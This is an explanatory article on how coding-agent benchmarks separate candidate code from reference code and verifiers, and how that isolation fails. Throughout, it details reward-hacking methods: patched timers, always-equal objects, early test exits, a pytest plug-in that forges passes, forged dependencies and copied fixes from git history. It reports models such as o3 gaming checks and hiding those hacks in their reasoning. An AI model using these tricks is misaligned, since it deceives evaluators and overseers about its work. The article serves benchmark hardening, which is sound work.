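# Isolating Candidate Code from Reference Code in Coding-Agent Evaluations

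## What a coding evaluation runs, and where candidate and reference meet

A coding evaluation tests how well an AI system writes software. An evaluator sets a programming task, an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files over many steps) writes code, and a program scores that code without a person reading it. A benchmark is a large collection of such tasks with a fixed scoring rule. AI companies publish benchmark scores to compare their models, and use much the same setup to train those models.

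The *candidate* is the code that the agent submits for scoring. Many tasks come with a *reference*, a trusted implementation whose output or running time sets the standard. The *harness* is the software that sets up the task, runs the code and records a score, and the *verifier* is the part of the harness that checks whether the candidate succeeded. These programs often run on one machine, sometimes inside one another. *Shared state* is anything that one of them can change and another later reads. When the candidate changes something that the verifier reads, the score may depend on that change as well as on the quality of the code.

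### From task to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known benchmark of repair work on real software. It contains 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the change the project's programmers made in response, which serves as the reference. The agent gets the text of the report or request and the project's code from before that change, and it submits a patch, a text file listing lines to add and remove.

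In the original procedure, the harness resets the project to its starting state, switches to an environment with the right libraries, and installs the project. It adds the test files that came with the human fix, applies the candidate's patch (trying one automatic repair if the patch does not fit), and runs the tests. A parser turns the printed log into a list of tests, each marked pass or fail. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the problem is gone. The rest passed both before and after, and are used to check whether the candidate broke anything else. The candidate resolves the task only if every test passes, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure. A task has about 120 tests on average, nine of them tied to the reported problem.

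The reference does not need to run here because Jimenez and colleagues ran it while building the benchmark and stored the outcomes. The candidate interacts with the verifier instead. This test program loads the candidate's code to exercise it, and the score comes from what the program prints.

In June 2024 SWE-bench moved the whole procedure into Docker containers. A container is a group of running programs that has its own view of the file system and network but shares the core of the host machine's operating system. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* lists the files each run saves for a task: the patch, the script that ran the tests, the full test output, the harness's own log, and a short report of the result.

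Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work, such as configuring a system or training a model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the four parts of a task: a written instruction, a container to work in, a test suite and a sample solution. The verifier examines the state in which the agent leaves the container, so there is no patch to collect. Harbor, the harness that now runs Terminal-Bench, copies the test folder into the environment at run time and starts a test script, according to the *Task Structure* page of its documentation. The script writes a number, typically 1 or 0, into a reward file, which Harbor reads as the score. The sample solution goes into the environment only when someone wants to check that the task is solvable.

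In this basic arrangement, the tests run in an environment the agent has already had time to change. In May, Harbor (2026) added an option to run the verifier in a separate sandbox, and Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs the agent and the verifier in separate containers.

### Tasks scored against a running reference

Speed benchmarks run the reference as well as the candidate. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sets 250 tasks in writing GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Each task supplies a reference written in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, and requires a faster replacement that produces the same output. Running times depend on the hardware, so the harness runs both versions on the same GPU.

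To check correctness, the harness gives both versions five random inputs and compares the outputs. When Ouyang and colleagues tried 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each, the 50 correct kernels passed every time and the 19 that computed wrong values failed every time, so five inputs would have been enough to tell them apart. This is decent evidence that the check catches honest mistakes, but no evidence that it catches code that a person or model has written to get past it.

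Then comes the timing. After three warm-up runs the harness times each version 100 times and takes the means:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{candidate}}}$$

If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speedup is 2. The benchmark's summary figure counts the share of its *N* tasks on which the candidate is both correct and faster than some threshold *p*:

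$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

Speedup is the reference's running time divided by the candidate's, so it rises if the candidate gets faster or the reference gets slower. If the reference normally takes 2 milliseconds but something slows it to 4 while the harness is timing it, a candidate that also takes 2 milliseconds earns a speedup of 2. SWE-bench records the reference's results before the candidate arrives, but in a speed benchmark the reference is still running and can be interfered with.

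### A toy harness

The whole arrangement fits in a short Python script. It scores a candidate sorting function against a reference sorting function.

```python
import random
import time
import reference
import candidate

data = [random.random() for _ in range(100_000)]

expected = reference.sort_list(list(data))
actual = candidate.sort_list(list(data))
correct = (actual == expected)

def mean_time(module):
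    total = 0.0
    for _ in range(100):
        numbers = list(data)
        start = time.perf_counter()
        module.sort_list(numbers)
        total += time.perf_counter() - start
    return total / 100

speedup = mean_time(reference) / mean_time(candidate)

with open("score.txt", "w") as f:
    f.write(f"{correct} {speedup:.2f}")
```

The script loads four modules. A module is a file or package of code that Python loads once and then keeps, so that every later import gets the same copy. Everything runs in one process, which is a running program together with its own region of memory; the operating system stops other processes from writing there, but nothing separates one function from another inside it. The two sorting functions never call each other. They still have a great deal in common:

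| What the two functions share | What it contains here |
| --- | --- |
| Interpreter | The single running copy of Python, with settings such as when to reclaim unused memory |
| Loaded modules | One copy each of `random`, `time`, `reference` and `candidate` |
| Files | The source code of both functions, `score.txt`, and whatever else the user's account can open |
| Environment variables | Named text settings that libraries read, for example how many threads to use |
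| Memory | The input list, the expected answer and the running totals |
| Clock | The `perf_counter` function that times both sides |
| Processor settings | Clock speed, power mode and the contents of the processor's caches |

Running the candidate in its own process would remove the interpreter, the loaded modules and the memory from this list, but both functions could still open the same files. A container with its own file system removes most of those shared files, and a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, separates the functions further. Two virtual machines on one physical computer still share its processor. Real harnesses offer a choice among these levels. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that can run agents directly on the local machine for quick development, in Docker for light isolation, or on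 virtual machines for large evaluations.

### Accidental and deliberate interference

Many of the errors caused by shared state are accidental. The toy script avoids one by passing each function a fresh copy of the input, `list(data)`. Without the copy, a reference that sorts its input in place would leave the list already sorted for the candidate. Many sorting methods are much faster on sorted input, so the measured speedup would be wrong even though neither function did anything improper.

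SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* warns that too many parallel workers slow the evaluation because they compete for the same machine. The harness also puts a time limit on each task. The SWE-bench guide has separate counts for failures that probably came from the environment and failures that could have come from either the environment or the patch. It also warns that the harness stores results by run name and task, so an engineer who evaluates a second patch under an old run name gets the first patch's result.

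Accidents like these mostly make scores noisy, helping some candidates and hurting others. Repeating the trials and averaging the results removes much of this noise. In KernelBench, the spread of repeated timings stayed under 3% of the mean. If the trials are independent, averaging 100 of them reduces the uncertainty of the mean to about 0.3%.

Some accidental errors do not average out. On the fastest KernelBench tasks, the fixed time needed to start a kernel could far exceed the time it spent computing and hide the difference between good and bad code. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the problems in *KernelBench v0.1* for that reason. Tasks can also develop defects after release as outside software changes. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found several kinds of defects, including this drift, in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them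 raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but left the ranking of 19 agents nearly unchanged. A hermetic task, which depends only on its declared inputs, would at least avoid this drift.

Deliberate interference by the candidate pushes the score towards a pass or a bigger speedup on every repetition, so running more trials doesn't correct it the way it reduces random noise. If the clock gives wrong readings, for example, the results of 100 trials may agree closely and still be wrong. To prevent a false score, the harness designer needs to remove the candidate's access to whatever it changed, or add a check that the candidate cannot influence.

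*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) catalogues several flaws, including "isolation failure", in which the agent and evaluator share an environment or even a process. The paper's audit produced working exploits for all ten popular benchmarks it examined. The paper also describes a related idea, the *trust boundary*, which is the line across which a harness must treat any data from the candidate as possibly false. The toy script has no such boundary.

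### Agents that hack and developers who cheat

Deliberate interference can come from the agent or from the people who entered it. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent earns its score without performing the intended task. Interference can count as deliberate even if the model didn't understand that it was breaking a rule. NIST, the US standards institute, argued in late 2025 that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, and that the model's intent is a separate issue. That seems right for scoring, because a harness can hardly detect motives, and a pass earned without doing the work is uninformative whatever the model intended.

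*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) defines a "surface pass" as any attempt that gets full credit from the verifier, however the agent got it. Some surface passes are unearned, but the study counts these as reward hacking only where a judge finds that the model exploited the benchmark or misrepresented its work. The other unearned passes lack sufficient evidence of hacking.

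Developer cheating is cheating by a person who controls the harness or the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control logic around the model). The Terminal-Bench team defines it as a submitter altering the benchmark to give their agent an advantage, or giving the agent task-specific information. The team's examples include an entry with modified time limits, whose makers said they had not known this was cheating. Another entry uploaded each task's test folder along with the agent, which its developer said was an accident. A third stored encrypted solutions in the agent's program file, and its makers apologised publicly.

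Cheating by a developer is not always easy to distinguish from reward hacking by an agent. The Terminal-Bench team reported that ForgeCode's agent begins by writing a file of instructions, and that in several cases it downloaded the solution into that file. The team lists this as cheating but set the affected trials to zero, which is its penalty for reward hacking. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues studied 364 attempts from the same entry, which was then top of the leaderboard. They call it developer cheating, with the scaffold covertly supplying answers. When they replaced the results of attempts that referred to the file with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and the entry dropped to 14th place.

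The two problems need different remedies. Better isolation inside the harness can stop an agent from reaching the answers or the scoring code, but it does little against a submitter who runs the harness on their own machine and can edit it. To address that case, Terminal-Bench now requires a full record of every passing attempt, so that others can see how the agent passed. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in their audit, where they count exploits that need a specially prepared agent as cheating and exclude them. Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, a set of 1,000 recorded attempts for testing automatic judges, labels the two separately, with 469 cases of harness-level cheating and 373 of task-level reward hacking. The set consists mostly of known offenders, so these counts don't show how common either problem is.

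### Where the scores go

People choose models and direct research partly based on benchmark results, but leaderboards show only the scores. NIST also points out that a benchmark with loopholes in effect penalises models that follow the intent of the instructions.

A false pass can do more damage in training than in evaluation. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, the score serves as the reward, and the training procedure makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A false pass therefore reinforces the behaviour that produced it, unlike random noise in the reward, which slows learning but favours no particular behaviour over many attempts. If changing shared state earns full marks more easily than solving the task, training will tend to produce a model that changes shared state. Harnesses are increasingly used for both evaluation and reinforcement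 learning; Terminal-Bench (2025), for example, advertised support for both when it introduced Harbor. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats hackable verifiers as a threat to the training signal as well as to rankings.

Wang and colleagues warn that models which learn to game evaluations carry those strategies into other settings. *CheatBench* (2026) cites an incident reported by OpenAI in which reward gaming contributed to the compromise of research infrastructure and then of a separate company.

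## Sharing one interpreter: imports, patched functions and test-runner plug-ins

The toy harness loads the candidate with `import candidate`, which runs the whole file before the harness calls the sorting function or measures anything. The operating system grants permissions to a process as a whole, so a candidate running in the harness's process can read or change anything the harness can.

### Modules, import paths and runtime patching

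When a program imports a module, Python first looks for the module's name in a table of modules it has already loaded. If the name is missing, Python searches the folders on the import path in order, runs the first file it finds with that name, and stores the result in the table. All code in the process shares one table and one import path, and any of it can change both.

An evaluation can go wrong if the candidate includes a file with the same name as a library that the verifier needs, because Python may find the candidate's file first on its import path. Many beginners cause the same problem by saving an exercise as `random.py`. Other programs in the same folder then stop working because Python loads the exercise instead of the standard random-number module.

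The toy script avoids this mix-up for `random`, `time` and `reference` by importing them before the candidate. But any code in the process can still replace a module's functions while the program runs, which is called runtime patching or monkey-patching. This is a normal technique in software testing. For example, a programmer testing a calendar might replace the clock with one that always reads 29 February. The toy harness looks up `perf_counter` in the `time` module each time it needs a reading, so if the candidate replaced that function, the harness would use the replacement.

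The candidate could tamper with more than the clock. It could replace the reference's sorting function, which would change the expected answer or make the reference slower. It could interfere with the random-number generator to make the test data predictable. Python also lets running code inspect the functions that called it and their variables, because debuggers need this. The variable `expected` holds the right answer before the candidate sorts anything, so the candidate could read it from there.

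Even the line that checks the answer, `actual == expected`, depends on the candidate. Python first calls the `__eq__` method of the object on the left, which the candidate supplied. For an ordinary list, this method compares the elements, but the candidate can define a class whose `__eq__` returns `True` for any expected value.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) lists three known ways to get past a Python test program. One is to use these always-equal objects. Another is for the candidate to end the test program early with the signal for success, before the program has recorded any failures. The third is a plug-in for the test program, which works on the most widely cited benchmark in the field.

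### The SWE-bench plug-in flaw

SWE-bench runs many of its tests with pytest, which finds a project's tests, runs them and prints the results. Pytest supports plug-ins, and it automatically loads any `conftest.py` file it finds in the project as one. Teams use these files to share set-up code between tests. A plug-in can also change how pytest records results, for example to mark a known failure as expected.

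Before running the tests, SWE-bench restores the test files that came with the human fix but keeps the candidate's changes to other files. If the candidate's patch adds a plug-in file, pytest therefore loads it. Wang and colleagues showed that a nine-line plug-in could rewrite every reported result as a pass. This would get nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the benchmark, marked as resolved without fixing any bugs. A false pass looks the same as a real one in the log, so a more careful log parser would not have helped.

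Removing unfamiliar plug-in files before the tests would close this route, but many projects have such files of their own, and a legitimate fix may need to edit one. It would also leave the larger problem, which is that the tests import project code the candidate has changed, and pytest runs it all in its own process.

Moving the tests to a clean machine has the same limit, because everything in the patch is still copied there. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes evaluating each patch in a separate environment during training, so that changes to the agent's own machine did not reach the verifier. It also describes having another model check passing submissions for signs of hacking.

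*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, gives test results a smaller role. An AI grader reads the test output together with the candidate's changes, so it can see if someone has rewritten the tests or cut them short. The grader ignores any hooks left in the workspace, and the harness takes the grade from the grader's own output. A forged pass therefore can't determine the score by itself. But the score now depends on a language model's judgement, which the candidate may try to influence through the text it prints. The benchmark puts tags around this text to keep the grader from mistaking it for instructions.

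### An answer string that AgentBench ran as code

Candidate code can enter the verifier's process even when the agent works elsewhere. AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks in several domains, includes database questions that the agent answers in text. Wang and colleagues found that when an answer looked like a list, the verifier passed it to Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code. The programmers presumably wanted to convert the text into a Python list, but any code in the answer also ran, with the verifier's permissions. An answer could therefore replace the function that compares answers, and every later answer would pass.

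Putting the agent and the verifier on separate computers would not have prevented this, because the harness passed the answer from one to the other and ran it. A simple fix is for the harness to use a Python parser that reads a list from text without running anything, and to reject any answer that does not have the expected form. This works because a database answer is only data, so the verifier never needs to execute it. Coding benchmarks cannot use this fix, because a sorting function or a bug fix has to run before anyone can test it.

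### Altered timers and METR's RE-Bench findings

Researchers demonstrated the flaws described so far on purpose, but in June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, reported on models that reward hacked unprompted. OpenAI's o3 model did so in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research-engineering tasks, according to the figure that Zhong and colleagues cite. In some runs, o3 altered the functions that timed its code. In others, it searched the running program for the grader's precomputed answer and returned it. The 30.4% includes every kind of reward hacking, not only these two.

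The rate also varied with the task. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces a test in which METR changed the wording of the instructions for a task about speeding up model training:

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with reward hacking |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to approaches the task's author would have had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
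| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that the script will aid Alzheimer's research, with a request to avoid shortcuts | 70% |

All five rates are multiples of 5, which suggests fairly few runs for each wording, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. But none of these requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, published a replication on RE-Bench's training-optimisation task. Another language model judged that o3 reward hacked in all 10 runs. Clearer instructions about what was forbidden made no difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number to 3 in 10, a drop unlikely to be chance even with so few runs. But the project covered only one task and lasted one week, and its author called the effect brittle.

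Models newer than o3 still cheat. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other publicly tested model. METR's estimate of how long a software task the model can handle was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. However, Rogero's survey of 2026 results finds no steady trend across models. Reward hacking increases with capability on some benchmarks and decreases on at least one.

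Timers are a popular target because one change to a shared clock affects every measurement. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a clock that always returns zero, which makes the candidate seem to take no time and the reported speedup infinite. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on the 235 GPU tasks in NVIDIA's benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench*, to produce strong baseline solutions. The harness rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking, and 134 of these (3.3% of all submissions) had replaced timing functions. These counts exclude any attempts that the checks missed.

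### Checks inside the same process

A harness designer who keeps everything in one process can still add defences. Published harnesses use four main ones, each of which covers only part of the problem.

**Saving trusted functions.** The toy harness could store its own copy of `perf_counter` before it imports the candidate. Later changes to the `time` module would then not affect the harness's readings. Zhong and colleagues' hardened version of KernelBench does this with Python's built-in functions and PyTorch's data types. This protects only the functions that the harness saves, and those may rely on others that it didn't save. The saved copy is also an object in shared memory, so the candidate can reach it even if it is stored under a private name. Python keeps track of live objects so that it can reclaim unused memory, and one hacking agent in Zhong and colleagues' experiments used that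 record to find the reference.

**Checking function addresses.** Every object in a running Python program has a memory address. If a timing function's name refers to a different address after the candidate code runs, something has replaced the function. Lin and colleagues' harness compares the addresses of its critical timing functions before and after the run, which is a quick, direct test for the most common kind of patching. The test doesn't detect changes to other objects that a function depends on, or a function that is replaced and then restored during the run. The designer also has to decide in advance which functions are critical.

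**Rejecting imitation types.** Some agents on SOL-ExecBench returned an object that looked like a PyTorch tensor (an array of numbers) but delayed the calculation until the harness compared the answers, after timing had ended. Lin and colleagues now accept only the exact tensor type and reject every variant of it. To handle always-equal objects, Hu and colleagues' stricter verifier converts the answer and the expected output to text and compares the two texts, so it doesn't use the object's own comparison method. Both checks examine only the answer, so they would accept a correct list that the candidate found in the harness's memory.

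**Scanning the source code.** A harness can also examine the candidate's code before running it. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) did this with fixed rules in *Kevin*, while training a model to write GPU kernels. In early experiments with smaller models, submissions often copied the reference implementation or inherited its method instead of containing a new kernel. A stronger model wrote kernels for the easy operations and left the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues therefore gave zero reward to any submission that used PyTorch's functional operators. Such a rule works when the task forbids something easy to recognise, but it would be useless for SWE-bench, where a legitimate patch may call almost any function.

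Lin and colleagues use a language model to read each submission, which can catch less predictable tricks. Yet some submissions to SOL-ExecBench stored compiled machine code as a text string and loaded it only when the program ran, so a reviewer of the source sees a long, meaningless string. Banning such strings would deal with this case, but in general the source shows only what a program might do.

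Scanning has the opposite weakness as well, because suspicious code may be harmless. Hu and colleagues point out that the code may never run, may fail to affect the result, or may accompany a solution that is correct anyway. They therefore ran each submission through two verifiers, an ordinary one that uses pytest and a strict one that calls the function directly in a separate process. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it met three conditions:

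$$\text{confirmed hack} \iff \text{known trick in the code} \;\wedge\; \text{passes with pytest} \;\wedge\; \text{fails the strict verifier}$$

The last condition would not be enough alone, because a strict verifier sometimes rejects an honest program for unrelated reasons. The test is conservative and detects only the three known tricks. It misses hardcoding, for example, although two of the models in the study also hardcoded the expected outputs for particular test cases.

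Any added check can also break honest solutions. The hardened KernelBench verifier disabled the Python features that let candidates inspect the functions that called them, but PyTorch's standard tool for compiling custom GPU code needs the same features. The final verifier blocked every attack in the test set but also rejected every honest solution. Zhong and colleagues' automated process missed this because it tested each change only on the reference solution, which never uses that tool. After they relaxed two of the defences, the verifier still blocked all the attacks and accepted 98% of honest attempts by one model and 92% by another.

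### Equal privileges

These defences share a weakness that better programming cannot remove, because they run in the same Python process as the candidate code. The operating system enforces a boundary between processes that ordinary code cannot switch off, but nothing enforces one between modules in the same process. A function that checks for tampering is an ordinary Python object, and the candidate can write to the memory that holds its settings and results. A further check on that function would be just as exposed.

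The model that writes the candidate code usually can't see the verifier, so it has to guess which functions the harness protects. It will often guess wrong, and a failed attempt at tampering may leave evidence. Checks inside the process are therefore useful for detecting tampering, particularly by tricks that are already common. When they detect nothing, they give much weaker grounds for trusting the score.

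In their audit, Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit they had found, and then looked for a new one. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but after the second search only four of the patched benchmarks had lost more than half of their hackable tasks. One of the four was AgentBench, whose verifier had no need to run the agent's text. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. They attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs, and describe flaws such as a shared process as "design choices to be undone".

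The hardened KernelBench verifier stopped every attack in its test set, but one of its six layers of defence ran the reference and the candidate in separate processes. The result therefore does not show that checks inside one process are enough. The attacks were also a fixed collection, written without access to the verifier, so the result is weak evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who could study the defences and try again.

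### What models learn from a shared process

If developers also use a verifier that can be tricked into a false pass for training, the model can learn to exploit it. Hu and colleagues trained four small open-weight models on programming problems, with the reward coming mainly from the ordinary pytest verifier. They used the strict verifier only to check whether the passes were genuine. In one set of runs, the instructions described the three tricks and ranged from asking the model to use them to prohibiting them. All four models' pass rates rose under pytest but stayed near zero under the strict verifier. Prohibiting the tricks delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

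In another set of runs, the models first trained on synthetic documents about the test environment. The later instructions never mentioned hacking, but all four models learned to hack. Two mostly ended the test program early, while another used the plug-in most often. The set-up is plausible because real models learn similar facts from software documentation, although the researchers did make the relevant knowledge easy to acquire. Reading the models' reasoning was an unreliable way to detect the hacks. The reasoning hid the trick or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of confirmed hacks for two models and in nearly all of them for the other two.

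Hard tasks make this kind of learning more likely. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model cannot write a correct kernel, the hacked attempts may be the only ones that receive any reward. Their training method compares each attempt with the others on the same task, so a single success among failures disproportionately influences the model. They saw more hacking from weaker models for this reason, and switched to a more capable one as part of their fix.

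The habit may also spread beyond programming tests. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of reward hacking in the company's production training environments. Hu and colleagues took their three tricks from this study. According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a model that behaves well in chat could still misbehave in agent work.

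The Anthropic researchers had more success with "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable. The model then learns to treat the hack as following instructions, which makes wider misbehaviour less likely. Nobody fully understands why this works, and later research has found gaps in it. The researchers recommend it as one safeguard among several. It also doesn't make the score more accurate, because a model allowed to hack the verifier still gets a false pass.

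Hacks can also pass from one model to another through shared code. Hu and colleagues gave models that had not been trained to hack ten passing submissions from other tasks, all written by a model that used the plug-in trick, and asked them to write their own code. Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. When the examples came from a model that ended the test program early, Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 18.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest the rates differ because a plug-in file looks like ordinary, reusable test code, while a bare exit command seems unrelated to the task. Having an agent review the code before delivery reduced hacks, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

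## Files, tools, repository history and network access left within reach

Running the candidate in a separate process keeps it out of the harness's memory, but anything it saves to disk remains after the process ends. An agent may also replace installed programs and download material from the internet before the verifier starts.

The verifier uses some of this material, such as a result file or a testing tool, to compute a score. Other material, such as a copy of the human fix, reveals the answer. Running the verifier on a clean machine protects it from altered files and tools, but a copied answer will still pass because it is correct.

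### Result files

FrontierSWE is a benchmark of 17 very hard software engineering tasks. It runs on Harbor, which reads each score from a reward file. Wang and colleagues found that the verifier ran in the same sandbox the agent had used, and that the agent could write to the reward file's folder. The verifier normally overwrites the file when it finishes. If an error stops the verifier before then, Harbor reads whatever number the agent wrote there as the score.

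The harness in effect treats the existence of a reward file as proof that the verifier ran. Emptying the folder just before verification and scoring a missing file as a failure would handle the aborted run. SWE-bench already scores tests missing from its log as failures. But these two changes don't help if the agent has also altered the programs the verifier uses to write the file.

Wang and colleagues recommend running the evaluation code outside the agent's container and copying the agent's work out before inspecting it. If the agent and the evaluation code must share a container, the operating system's file permissions should keep the agent out of the verifier's folders. This works only if the agent has an ordinary user account. Many containers give it an administrator account by default, which can override those permissions.

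### Replaced programs and forged dependencies

A typical verifier relies on other programs, such as a Python interpreter, a test runner and a compiler. An agent with permission to install software can usually replace them. *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks* (hrbrmstr, 2026) summarises how researchers at Berkeley made Terminal-Bench's tests pass by replacing system programs. Harbor copies in the test files only after the agent has finished, which protects the tests but not the programs that run them.

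SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks from Scale AI, had the same weakness. Its verifier restored the test files but not the installed programs. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) showed in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a scripted agent could get full marks by replacing the Python interpreter, without editing any of the project's code.

They also saw models tamper with dependencies, the outside libraries a project needs. Their harness blocked internet access, so agents could not download missing libraries. In a few runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and an open-weight model called Inkling forged a library version or altered the machine's stored copy. All these solutions passed in the agent's own environment. The agents may only have wanted to get their code to compile, but the passes were still false.

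In response, Dan and colleagues extract the agent's edits as a patch and grade it in a new container the agent has never touched. All the solutions with forged dependencies failed this second test because the patch did not include the forged files.

A fresh environment also prevents some accidents that penalise honest candidates. In one case, an agent's ordinary use of version control left old compiled files that looked up to date, so the verifier loaded the code from before the fix. In a side experiment that graded agents in their own containers, 13 trials failed because the scaffold and the verifier used different copies of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. The agent had rebuilt a component with one copy, and the verifier crashed when it loaded the component with the other.

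Forgeries inside the patch still get through, as the plug-in file does on SWE-bench. Dan and colleagues audit the patches for signs of forgery, such as large new folders that imitate someone else's library. The method is also harder to apply to tasks that produce no patch, such as configuring a machine, where the harness designer has to choose which files and services to carry over.

Recent versions of Terminal-Bench suggest that isolation is feasible. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes attacks on the harness of Terminal-Bench 4.1, of which only one, a bypass involving the proof language Lean, succeeded.

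### Answers in repository history and public files

One problem with benchmarks built from real bugs is that someone has already published the fixes. Programmers use a program called Git to record a project's history as a series of saved changes, called commits. When SWE-bench resets a project to its state before the human fix, the visible files change, but Git can still store the later commits.

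In September 2025, issue 465 on SWE-bench's GitHub page documented that agents could find the fix in later commits in the repository history. The maintainers had tried to remove such commits but missed some. They have since repaired the environments. SWE-Bench Pro turned out to have the same leak.

The makers of IQuest-Coder-V1 announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project history. Counting those answers as failures would lower the score to about 61%, which is probably too low because the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

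Models can also pick up the habit in training. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, trained in environments that still contained the later commits. The researchers used keywords to count commands that search the history, and saw the model come to rely on looking at those commits. The keyword count measures attempts, some of which may have been innocent or found nothing.

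The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four of its agent benchmarks were open to cheating through leaked repository history or web searches. The developers removed the leaked history before running their own models and offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers.

Answers can leak through ordinary files too. The public code repository for NetArena, a benchmark of network-management tasks, included all 5,000 questions and answers for one of its applications. An agent that could read the file could match each question to its answer without working it out. A harness could prevent this during the test by leaving the file out of the agent's environment and blocking the repository's website, though a model might still have memorised the answers in training. Wang and colleagues conclude that isolation cannot help, because the answers are part of the benchmark's own distribution,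 but that seems too strong.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers say the most common loophole they see is agents finding solutions on the internet. A small clue can prompt the search. In one case from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, an agent was working on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. It tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, which was newer than the fix. When the bug did not appear, the agent inferred that someone had already solved it and went looking for the solution.

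### Leftovers from earlier trials

Evaluators usually run each task several times, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If the attempts share an environment, the agent can find what an earlier attempt left behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks in the company's internal evaluations by reading the Git history of previous trials.

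A build cache stores compiled code so that the next build can skip work already done. If candidates can write to a shared cache, one candidate's score may partly depend on another's code.

Anthropic also warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make many trials fail together. This weakens the usual remedy of averaging repeated trials. If each result has variance σ² and every pair of results has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean of *n* trials is:

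$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

With 100 trials and a correlation of 0.1, the term in brackets is 10.9, so the trials are only about as informative as nine independent ones.

The standard solution is to start every trial from the same saved image and discard the container afterwards. This takes longer because each trial repeats some of the set-up, but a cache that is read-only for candidates recovers part of the lost time. Build systems that accept only declared inputs are a more thorough solution.

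### How scores change under stricter harnesses

Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model with internet access copied the reference solution from GitHub word for word on 351 tasks that it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model still passed 237 of them. It could therefore pass about two thirds of these tasks without downloading the answer, although it may have remembered some of the fixes from training.

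In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain made a broader comparison for Cursor between a standard harness and a strict one. The standard harness gave the agent access to the project history and the internet. The strict harness replaced the history with a single commit while the agent worked, then restored it for scoring. It also blocked internet access, except to an approved list of sites that supply software libraries.

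| Model | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
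| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

The words in brackets are settings for how much effort the model puts in. SWE-bench Multilingual covers several programming languages.

The stricter harness also changed the ranking of the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from 15th to 8th, while Composer 2.5 dropped from 9th to last.

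Cursor sells Composer and promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative to public ones, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable. However, it also reported that its own model had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro, which does not help it sell that model.

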